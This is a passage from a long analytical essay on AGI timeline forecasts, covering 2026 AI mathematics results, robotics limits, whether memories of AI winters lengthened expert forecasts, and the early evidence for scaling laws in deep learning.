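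LEAP also asked when panelists will agree that AGI exists, which may not be when it first exists. Experts could argue for years about whether a system qualifies, or an impressive system could persuade them too early. In a similar earlier question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panelists would choose each of several scenarios, then reported the shares as probabilities. It revised the report after critics objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question does ask for a probability, but it is still the probability that panelists will agree AGI exists.

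The institute also measured how views had changed over nine months, but it asked about AI's impact by 2040, not the date of AGI. Respondents rated impact on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, both groups' averages rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for the superforecasters.

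### After the Riemann proof

The panel answered before AI's most famous results in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede list several of them in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in September and hundreds of other solutions in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Anthropic's models. Both problems are among the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Riemann proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that a dinner guest had asked him the night before whether such a proof was still "several more years" away.

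Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it didn't mean AGI had arrived. In his view, AGI wouldn't have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, adds that the work relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had spent years writing. Medicine and business have nothing similar. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess.

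The point about guidance matters for HLMI, which requires machines to work without help. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) likewise notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude, by Anthropic's account, also writes most of the company's code.

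Marcus's best argument is that Lean can check whether a model's proof is right, but nothing can check as reliably whether a model has negotiated a good contract. Yudkowsky describes the scope of the Riemann proof in much the same way, though he draws a far more alarming conclusion from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as expecting the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". But Yudkowsky thinks that this includes making AI better at making AI, which could then bring everything else within reach. So the two disagree mainly about whether success at checkable tasks will spread to other tasks.

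In October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system behind OpenAI's results might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or might have no generality at all, and that OpenAI had published too little to tell. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, which is consistent with its arriving in 2029.

Others accuse the sceptics of changing their standards. Within a week of the announcement, a fellow researcher told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI can't be creative because no AI has ever come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, says that people have never moved the goalposts so frantically. His complaint is fair about his colleague, but not about people who still hold to the 2016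 forecast. Ever since the survey was written, their standard has been that AI must be able to do every task, and proving theorems is only one of them.

### LeCun's hundred terabytes

LeCun thinks developers are using the wrong kind of data. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports his calculation. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, each roughly a word and about three bytes long, for a total of close to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes. So a small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

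His figures don't establish that. People who are born blind receive none of this visual data and still develop human intelligence. Much of what the eye sends is also repetitive, so equal numbers of bytes needn't contain equal amounts of useful information. He may still be right that text leaves out much of the information about objects and forces that a robot needs.

Even then, LeCun's argument is against one method and doesn't imply a late date. Developers can also train models on video, in simulations or on robots' experience. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to build "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, at his startup AMI. If he succeeds, AGI could come well before 2061.

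### Clean tasks and messy ones

Software is probably what AI does best after mathematics. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reported in July that the best models often complete tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours. The testing organisation METR could no longer measure them well because it had run out of hard enough tasks. METR measures the length of task a model completes half the time, and that length had been doubling every four months.

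Wiblin gives several reasons not to infer that AI will soon do everyone's job. METR's tasks have clear specifications. The professionals in the comparison had never seen the code before, and someone who worked with it daily might be up to ten times faster. When models have a 50% success rate, retrying also won't fix every failure. By METR's rule of thumb, models always succeed at about a third of such tasks, sometimes succeed at another third, and never succeed at the rest, so an employer couldn't dismiss all its programmers and rely on the models.

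Open-ended research is harder to check than code. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, leading AI agents carried out research projects and wrote papers about them, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. These were first results, and the team plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

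Kapoor and Narayanan are often counted among the sceptics because of an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), but they use "normal" to describe technologies like electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI's abilities do. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference "We're not AI skeptics" and said that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, breaks the pattern. HLMI exists once machines can do the work, even if nobody employs them, so slow adoption is no reason to expect it to arrive late.

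### Physical work

Robots are the best evidence for a late date. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that anyone can try a chatbot, while most people know the new robots only from videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. There are early signs of improvement, such as a model from the startup Physical Intelligence that nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task nobody had trained it to do.

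The roboticist Rodney Brooks co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". In July 2026, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he had seen no reliable demonstration of a robot helping an elderly person with even one task, such as washing or getting out of bed.

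Driving is the main success, though only a partial one. After the Riemann proof, LeCun joked that an AI that still can't drive is an odd sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*). Waymo's taxis do drive with nobody at the wheel, but Brooks notes that they request advice from remote staff when their software can't resolve a situation, and that the company pays gig workers to close doors passengers have left open.

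These failures matter a great deal for HLMI because it arrives only when AI can do the last remaining task. If Brooks is right about hands, HLMI can't arrive before 2037, even if AI excels at proving theorems. But that doesn't justify a forecast of 2061. Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. If dexterity needs one new idea and somebody has it this year, the demonstration would come between 2036 and 2046. His longer periods, 20 years or more for mass adoption and over 50 to reshape an economy, cover what happens after the demonstration. When a reader suggested that AI was shortening all these periods, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake about every earlier technology he had discussed.

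### Judging a forecast before its date

The 2016 forecast can be judged before 2061, its median date, because it also gave probabilities for earlier dates. It has done well on HLMI itself. It gave a 90% chance that HLMI would not arrive by 2025, whereas someone who gave HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by then gave that outcome only 60%. The evidence so far favours the long forecast over that one by 1.5 to 1.

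The passage of time alone pushes the forecast later. It gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061, so a respondent who had since learned only that HLMI hadn't arrived by 2025 would now give it a 44% chance (40/90) by 2061. The case for an earlier date has to rest on what AI has learned to do in the meantime, which the forecasters of the 2020s have predicted less well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over fifteen years, and it happened in roughly the first year. A forecast of 30% for that year would have been five times better, measured by the probability it gave to what happened.

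One such surprise should lower confidence in the panel's date of 2050, but it doesn't discredit the panel, most of whose members weren't surveyed in 2016. How much confidence should fall depends on the disagreement between Marcus and Yudkowsky. If the experts underestimated AI in general, 2050 is probably too late, but if they underestimated it only where a computer can check the answer, the surprise is little evidence about when a robot will be able to nurse someone.

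The absence of HLMI in 2030 won't settle whether the long forecasts were right, because it is likely under those forecasts and possible under many of the short ones. Bengio's 2023 range of 5 to 20 years, for example, extends to 2043. More theorems won't help much either, because both sides now expect them.

Robots would provide better evidence. The long forecasts would be hard to defend if by 2030 a company sold a robot that could cook, clean and care for an elderly person in an unfamiliar home, without a remote operator and for less than a carer's wages. Brooks expects that a robot able just to find its way around almost any American home will not be on sale before 2030. The forecasts would also be weaker if expert reviewers regularly accepted papers from AI agents working on their own, or if most LEAP panelists agreed that AGI existed. The panel's median answers imply only about a 20% chance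 of such agreement by 2039.

The short forecasts would look doubtful if, after four more years of growth in computing power, agents still couldn't do open-ended research and robots still failed at tasks they hadn't seen. They would look even more doubtful if AI had taken over most AI research by 2030 and robots had hardly improved, because many people who expect HLMI soon are relying on automated research to solve the remaining problems.

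## Did memory of the AI winters lengthen the forecasts?

The strong version of the underreaction view holds that memories of the AI winters lengthened the forecasts, and researchers can test this without waiting to see when HLMI arrives. If it is true, people in the field must still have had those memories in the 2010s, and those with the most vivid memories should have given later dates than their colleagues. There is plenty of evidence that people in the field remembered the winters, but very little that these memories changed anyone's forecast.

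Some of what the field remembered was also wrong, starting with the promises themselves.

### What the pioneers promised

Muehlhauser read the early predictions in context and concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, though some of the most quoted examples exaggerate it. Good's predictions are authentic. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means between 13 and 30. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date of the explosion of progress that such a machine would set off. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. The 1962 and 1970 predictions aren't for quite the same event, but his date slipped by sixteen years over those eight years, which happens to match the rate implied by Laplace's rule.

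Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 and lived until 2016. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

In his best-known line, from 1960, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. That does not settle the question, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines are better at it, as long as the machines' lead is larger elsewhere. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, also quotes Simon predicting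 in 1960 that machines able to replace people in every function of an organisation would arrive in "much less than 25 years". Simon did overpredict, though retellings of what he said are not always accurate. American Heritage (2001) gave his deadline as 1985, five years later than the 1960 text implies.

Minsky may never have made the most notorious prediction, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Brad Darrach attributed it to him in a November 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a robot built at Stanford. Minsky denied it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

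Minsky later said he had really agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, so nobody can be sure he was that cautious in 1970.

### The survey of 1972

Famous predictions come from people who wanted to make predictions. A better sample comes from a survey of 1972, which Donald Michie, who ran an AI laboratory at Edinburgh, reported in 1973. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, and Muehlhauser gives the results. When asked when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

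The median answer was therefore between 20 and 50 years. If the answers in that range were spread evenly, the median was about 42 years, which would put the date at roughly 2014. The plain median in the 2016 survey was 40 years.

Researchers surveyed in 1972 were already saying "about forty years" before the first supposed winter began, since Lighthill's report came out in 1973. This is evidence against blaming the winters for the long forecasts. The researchers had already seen some failures. In 1966 an official American report had found no prospect of useful machine translation, and the government stopped paying for it. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that simple neural networks couldn't do certain things. So the respondents may have been somewhat chastened, but they hadn't been through a collapse of the whole field.

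Michie's respondents didn't say how confident they were, and "adult human level" is a looser target than HLMI. The match between the 42-year and 40-year figures could be a coincidence. But the survey shows that researchers can forecast about forty years without having been through an AI winter.

### One episode of overprediction

Muehlhauser found that the evidence on the 1980s is mixed but leans against the common story that AI researchers repeated their 1960s mistake of promising thinking machines. Companies and governments spent heavily on expert systems, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But the sellers mostly promised programs that could do one specialist's job. One of the first successful systems configured orders for the computer maker DEC, which said it was saving $40 million a year.

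Even the excited press was careful about general intelligence. A 1982 Fortune article opened by asking whether AI researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough, but was mostly about how hard it was to make narrow programs work. It quoted Patrick Winston of MIT, who said "We're being whipsawed by our history" and feared another cycle of romantic expectations and disappointment.

Some projects were more ambitious. Doug Lenat's Cyc, which began in the early 1980s, aimed to give a computer enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that Lenat expected this to take about 2,000 person-years. Lenat came close to promising AGI, but Cyc was one project, and most of the money went elsewhere.

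Published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive nearly disappeared between 1971 and 1992. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions from those years, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and none from the people selling expert systems. Moravec and Waltz both extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match their estimates of the brain's.

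Muehlhauser thinks many experts stopped discussing human-level AI as a medium-term possibility partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The gap fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it. The contractors who assembled the collection for MIRI missed several forecasts that Muehlhauser came across, and about 70% of the 65 they included came from early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Researchers who weren't promising AGI also had little reason to publish a date for it, whether or not the earlier failures embarrassed them.

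The record therefore contains one clear episode in which researchers promised AGI too soon, and a later one in which they promised useful products too soon. Someone who remembers both as failed AGI forecasts counts one failure too many and may adjust their own forecast for the extra one too, which is a variant of the double-counting objection. The bust of the late 1980s was a good reason to doubt sales figures for expert systems, but it was weak evidence about how long AGI would take.

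### Which decades were cold?

Haigh disputes that the earlier winter happened at all. He points out that the main American interest group for AI grew much faster than its parent society, the Association for Computing Machinery, and that by 1978 one in eleven of the society's members belonged to it. Mentions of artificial intelligence in English-language books rose steadily through the 1970s. Nils Nilsson, a pioneer who wrote a history of the field, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 its "boomtimes".

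Haigh also doubts that the Lighthill report caused the field to decline internationally. Britain's research council had commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. In the United States, the military's research agency became stricter about funding because Congress stopped it from supporting work without a direct military use. Congress was worried about the Pentagon's influence on universities during the Vietnam War. Neither decision was simply a punishment for bad forecasts. In Haigh's view, the story of a winter from 1974 to 1980 comes more from online summaries, including Wikipedia's, than from historians. If so, some of the 2016 respondents may have learned online about a winter that most researchers in the 1970s wouldn't have recognised.

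*Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts that the later AI winter happened and argues that it lasted much longer than the usual dates of 1987 to 1993 suggest. It reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999, and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Grants became harder to get, which hurt students and young researchers most. But the paper found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the subject in large numbers.

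### How the memory lasted

Researchers were passing on the memory before that winter arrived. Many accounts credit the 1984 panel with coining "AI winter", but in the transcript by McDermott and colleagues, Drew McDermott says that "some" already used the term. He says the uneasy people were those who had been in the field for "more than the last four years or so". The newcomers, who had arrived with the boom, were presumably calmer. We would expect this difference if memory of earlier setbacks made researchers more cautious, though McDermott was describing a mood he hadn't measured.

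On the same panel, Roger Schank said he was worried "not that expectations are too high, but that expectations are too low". He meant that researchers had turned to building products and forgotten that they were nowhere near solving the scientific problem. Caution about AGI in the 1980s could therefore come from a loss of interest in it as well as from shame about old promises.

After the bust, many researchers avoided calling their work "artificial intelligence". Haigh writes that the winter had stigmatised the term, and that until recently people usually promoted neural networks as machine learning, deep learning or big data. A speaker in Edge's *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* recalls that people who now say they do AI would have said "I do statistics" two years earlier.

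Stigma was only part of the reason. The AI establishment had long favoured programs that manipulate symbols, and many people who worked on pattern recognition had always belonged to a separate community, often in engineering departments. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee, but few were interested. The researchers surveyed in 2016 came from NIPS and ICML, conferences that grew out of that separate community. Many of them would have seen the expert-systems bust as the other community's failure.

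Yann LeCun also remembered failures specific to neural networks. In a 2013 Google+ post, he wrote that AI had "'died' about four times in five decades because of hype" and that neural networks had suffered twice, in the late 1960s and again in the mid-1990s. Marcus (2014) quotes the post at length in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again*, a New Yorker article. Haigh counts only one winter and Muehlhauser only one episode of AGI hype, so either LeCun was counting smaller setbacks or he remembered more failures than there had been. Marcus adds that Steven Pinker wrote back "We're back in 1985!" after reading recent newspaper coverage of brain-like computers.

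In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, excerpted in *Brains, real and metaphorical*, LeCun blamed the winters on people who "claimed things they couldn't deliver". Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* later quoted the same sentence as a warning. Both quotations express one man's view. He was telling journalists and startups not to exaggerate, and he gave no date for AGI in either, so the quotations are evidence of what he thought people should say in public, not of how long he thought AGI would take.

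Two other researchers came closer to saying that memory of the AI winters lengthened forecasts. In October 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in Nevada. *Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2005), a blog post that appears to excerpt John Markoff's New York Times article on the race, quotes Moravec as saying that many informed observers had expected such problems to remain unsolved for many decades, "based on decades of disappointing experimental results". *Any progress towards AI at all?* (BillK, 2005), a mailing-list post, reproduces the opening of Markoff's article, which describes AI as a field that had "overpromised and underdelivered" for decades.

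Moravec's observers were wrong because they extrapolated from past failure. But the failures he meant were experiments that hadn't worked, which are evidence of difficulty, not forecasts that had embarrassed anyone. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went further in 2018. She wrote in the New York Times that in decades of work on AI she had seen similar predictions of human-level AI fail, and that she was certain the latest ones would fall short too. Mitchell, who had started her PhD as the expert-systems boom was ending, was stating the strong version in the first person.

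People still remembered the AI winters when the last of the long forecasts were made. On 25 December 2019, *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019) republished passages from the 1984 transcript on the grounds that they described the feelings of many AI researchers "today".

A typical respondent had therefore very likely heard of the winters. But people can know about a past failure and give it the right weight, or too little, so only a comparison of forecasts can show whether the memory lengthened them.

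### Before and after

The simplest comparison is between surveys taken before and after the real winter. In Michie's survey, taken before it, 59% of respondents expected human-level AI within 50 years. At the 2006 anniversary conference, 23 of the 123 people who answered (19%) chose 50 years or less, a drop of about two-thirds.

Another 34 years without AGI, from 1972 to 2006, would have had a similar effect on forecasts even without any winter. Under Laplace's rule, a forecaster in 1972, after 16 years without success, has a median of 17 more years. By 2006, the same forecaster has a median of 51. Someone who applied the rule mechanically would therefore have moved from "within 20 years" to "more than 50 years" without feeling any embarrassment. The two groups also answered different questions, since the conference asked about simulating every aspect of human intelligence.

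Forecasts then got shorter again, and by 2016 the median was about the same as in 1972. If the memory of the winter had lengthened forecasts in 2006, it had either weakened by 2016 or been outweighed by the success of deep learning. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these possibilities, because everyone in the field lived through the same history. A better test compares people who had different exposure to the winter.

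### Veterans and newcomers

If memories of the AI winters lengthened forecasts, researchers who lived through a winter should give later dates than those who arrived afterwards. Grace and colleagues tested something close to this in their 2016 survey. They regressed the logarithm of each respondent's median number of years until HLMI on seniority (years since starting a PhD), citations, gender, region and question wording. They concluded that seniority did not predict timelines.

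The estimate itself is slightly positive. The coefficient on seniority was 0.097 for each standard deviation, and since the outcome is a logarithm, the effect on the forecast is a multiplication:

e^0.097 ≈ 1.10

A respondent one standard deviation more senior gave timelines about 10% longer, for example 44 years instead of 40. That direction is consistent with the causal claim, but the standard error (0.131) was larger than the estimate (p = 0.47). The 95% confidence interval runs from timelines 15% shorter to 42% longer, or from 34 to 57 years where a less senior colleague would say 40. The survey did not detect an effect of seniority, but it could easily have missed a fairly large one.

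A similar survey would need about fourteen times as many respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% effect. Recruiting more veteran researchers would work better, because the 2016 survey had few. Its median respondent had worked in the field for six years, since about 2010. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for the researchers who did not respond. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, and for most purposes they are, but they mean that researchers who could remember an AI winter were underrepresented in the sample.

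Another limitation of the regression is that it adjusts for citations, and senior researchers tend to have more of them. The coefficient therefore compares veterans with equally cited newcomers. Newcomers with that many citations are unusual, so an unadjusted comparison of the two groups might give a different answer.

The veterans of the winters were too few to have produced the long median, whatever they thought. Most respondents had known only good times. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents whether machine learning had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their careers, 67% said the second half and 10% the first. If the winters lengthened these people's forecasts, it was through what others had told them.

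### Investors who lived through losses

Second-hand memory may be much weaker than first-hand memory. The best evidence comes from finance. In *Depression Babies* (2011), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used household surveys from 1960 to 2007 to test whether Americans who had lived through bad years for the stock market behaved differently. People who had experienced low returns over their lives were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own shares, and more pessimistic about future returns. Those who did own shares put less of their money into them. The pessimism about returns is the finding closest to a long AI forecast.

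Malmendier and Nagel found that people give extra weight to what they have lived through. Recent years count most, but returns from decades earlier still have some influence. A person who learned equally from all the available evidence would give the returns of the 1930s the same weight whether or not they were alive then, since anyone can look them up.

This supports one part of the strong version, because it shows that living through a disappointment can lower people's expectations long afterwards, by more than the evidence justifies. It also weakens the case for applying the idea to the 2016 survey. If living through a loss affects people more than reading about it, a median respondent who began in 2010 should have been less affected by the winters than by the boom that followed.

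The weight of the winter in a researcher's experience depends heavily on when it ended. A rough estimate can assume that experience begins with the PhD and that the weight of each year rises in a straight line from zero at that point to its maximum in the present, which is roughly the pattern for investors. For someone who started in 1985 and answered in 2016, the years from 1987 to 1993 then carry only about 7% of the total weight, while the deep-learning years from 2012 carry 29%. If the winter lasted until 2010, as Haigh's account suggests, it carries 65%. For someone who started in 2010, the years from 2012 carry 95%. On either dating, the deep-learning years carry much less weight for the veteran than for the newcomer, so an experience effect should make the veteran more cautious.

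Malmendier and Nagel had nearly fifty years of data, so they could compare people of the same age who had lived through different markets. A survey from a single year doesn't allow this comparison, because everyone who remembers the 1980s is also older. If veterans had given later dates in 2016, the reason might equally have been the winter, their age, or thirty years of finding research hard.

### Asia and North America

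The largest difference in the 2016 survey was the 44-year gap between the forecasts of respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and in North America. Grace and colleagues found a slightly wider gap between the two countries with the most respondents, with a median of 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. The gap remains in the regression after adjusting for seniority, so it isn't only because one group was younger.

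Someone who holds the strong version of the claim might attribute this to memories of the winters. The winters were mainly British and American, and Haigh notes that in South Korea AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when they were supposedly frozen. On this view, researchers who grew up in a place without a winter would have had less pessimism to unlearn.

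But region is a poor stand-in for memory of the AI winters. Asia includes Japan, which had its own disappointment with the ambitious Fifth Generation project its government launched in 1981. Many of the Asian respondents had also moved abroad to study or work, where they would have heard the same stories as their American colleagues. Most of the Americans had started their careers long after 1993. The two groups also differed in schooling, in the press they read, and perhaps in their attitude to technology. Any of these differences could have affected forecasts that many respondents had barely considered.

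Compared with Asians' timelines in the regression, Europeans' were about 1.7 times as long and North Americans' about 2.9 times as long. The European figure is hard to interpret as evidence for or against an effect of the AI winters, because it combines Britain, which suffered the most direct blow of the 1970s, with countries that Lighthill's report did not affect.

The answers about particular jobs are more informative. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do four specific jobs, and they report the median answers by region, in years from 2016.

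| What machines could do | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a truck | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Sell in a shop | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Perform surgery | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| Do AI research | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| Every occupation | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Self-driving vehicles were a major American failure of the 1980s. The military had made them a test case for its AI programme but abandoned its flagship vehicle at the end of 1987, and McDermott's worst case for an AI winter had begun with autonomous vehicles that "fail to roll". If memories of such failures had lengthened American researchers' forecasts, we would expect North Americans to give later dates for self-driving vehicles than Asians did. Yet the two groups' forecasts differed by no more than half a year.

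The claim could still hold if memory matters only where there is little current evidence, since in 2016 people could already watch a car drive itself. That is plausible, and it fits the larger gap for full automation. But automating AI research was also far off and hard to picture, and the North American median for it was only about 13% longer than the Asian one, while the Europeans were the most optimistic of all. If pessimism about AI grew with distance, it should have affected those forecasts too. The pattern looks more like several groups improvising answers, which the rolling-horizon explanation would also predict.

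### Data that could settle it

A first test could use the individual answers from the 2016 survey to compare the dates and reasons given by respondents who entered the field before 1990 with those given by respondents who entered after 2010, without adjusting for citations. Grouping respondents by country would be more useful than by continent. If memory matters, researchers trained in Japan, where a national AI project had disappointed, should give later dates than those trained in South Korea, where the field kept growing.

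Repeated surveys would let researchers compare the forecasts of people who were the same age but had entered AI under different conditions, as half a century of household data did for investors. But Muehlhauser knew of no survey on human-level AI between 1972 and 2005, a period that includes the whole expert-systems boom and most of the winter. Private documents might fill part of the gap. If researchers in the 1990s wrote "twenty years" in letters to friends and "fifty years" in print, then fear of embarrassment changed their published forecasts but not their beliefs.

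An experiment could isolate the effect of the memory by giving half the respondents a short account of Simon's and Good's failed predictions before asking when they expect AGI, and giving the other half something unrelated. Respondents who already knew the story would learn nothing from the reminder, so if it lengthened their forecasts, the cause would be bias and not information. But anyone who ran the experiment now would be testing people who have used ChatGPT, and their answers would be weak evidence of how the same reminder would have affected a researcher in 2016.

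## What evidence for scaling existed before 2020, and who acted on it?

Researchers could have underreacted to deep learning because they failed to extrapolate its growth, even if they remembered no AI winter. Whether they did depends on what evidence of that growth was available when they made their forecasts. The 2016 survey ran in May and June, and Zhang and colleagues collected most of their answers in September and October 2019. A result from 2017 can therefore help show that the 2019 forecasts underreacted, but not that the 2016 ones did.

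### Moravec's thousand-dollar computer

The oldest version of the argument was about hardware. Moravec wrote in 1998 that AI research had "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years because its computers were too weak, and that the next fifty would go much faster. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes his forecast. Moravec thought supercomputers would be powerful enough for AI years before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for prestigious work such as physics simulations. AI would have to wait until a machine costing about $1,000 was fast enough. He expected that price to buy computing power between a lizard's and a mouse's in the 2010s, and enough to rival a human in the 2020s.

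Moravec's forecast was about computers, and assumed that somebody would find the right algorithms once the computers were there. Gwern read Moravec in the mid-2000s and didn't believe it. In his 2024 *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he said it had "seemed like magical thinking" to expect that buying a lot of computers would produce advanced AI.

By 2016 there was also a more specific reason to doubt forecasts based on computing power. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, looked at attempts to forecast when affordable computers would match the processing power of a brain. He concluded that they might have done so already. If they had, hardware alone wasn't enough, since nobody had built AGI, and he gave these extrapolations little weight.

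### AlexNet's two graphics cards

The first strong evidence that the algorithms would follow came from the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs tried to name the object in a photograph. A program got five guesses per picture, and its error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. The best error rate usually fell by about 3 percentage points a year, but in 2012 AlexNet, a neural network built by Hinton and two of his students, cut it by 9.4 points.

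AlexNet trained on two graphics cards with a list price of $500 each, in a computer that Gwern estimates cost about $1,500. That is close to the price at which Moravec had expected AI to take off. According to *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, the network's design and training method would have been "extremely recognizable" to Yann LeCun in 1989. Most of what had changed since then was the computers, the software and the amount of data.

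Karnofsky reports that the lowest error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. On a standard speech transcription test, the error rate fell from about 24% to 16% in 2011, when researchers switched to deep networks, and to 8% by 2015. Advances in Atari games and Go followed.

A survey respondent in 2016 could have known all of this. The evidence showed that one fairly simple method was improving quickly at several seemingly unrelated tasks, but not how much further it would improve. No published graph related the amount of data or compute to performance across different tasks. Gwern remembers wondering whether AlexNet was an isolated success or the start of what Moravec had predicted.

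### Power laws

That graph appeared in December 2017, eighteen months after the first survey, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu. They took leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and trained versions of them on increasingly large portions of the same data, starting with as little as 0.1% and roughly doubling the amount each time. At each step they looked for the model size that did best. The experiments took about fifty years of processing time, spread over many graphics chips.

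In all four areas, the error followed a power law:

error = α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the task and the model, and the exponent β is negative and measures how quickly the error falls. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^β. A power law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, so it is easy to extend to larger datasets.

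Theorists had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1. Hestness and colleagues found values between −0.07 and −0.35, so real systems learned much more slowly from extra data than the theory implied. They also found that a better design lowered the whole line without making it steeper, so it gave a one-off improvement and more data kept helping at the same rate. They expected each line to flatten eventually, once only errors from randomness in the data remained.

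Hestness and colleagues cite earlier hints of smooth scaling in a 2001 language experiment that used subsets of a billion words, and in the paper on Baidu's own speech system, Deep Speech 2, whose first author was Dario Amodei. But a 2017 study of image recognition concluded that accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the amount of data, and Gwern's bibliography of scaling papers includes a negative result from 2016, with the note "wrong, but why?" Before the end of 2017, someone looking for evidence of smooth scaling would have found a few papers that disagreed with each other.

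### From compute to GPT-2

Hestness and colleagues had measured how performance changed with more data. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that developers were increasing compute tenfold a year, doubling it about every three and a half months. Someone who read both could at least have asked where the two trends would lead.

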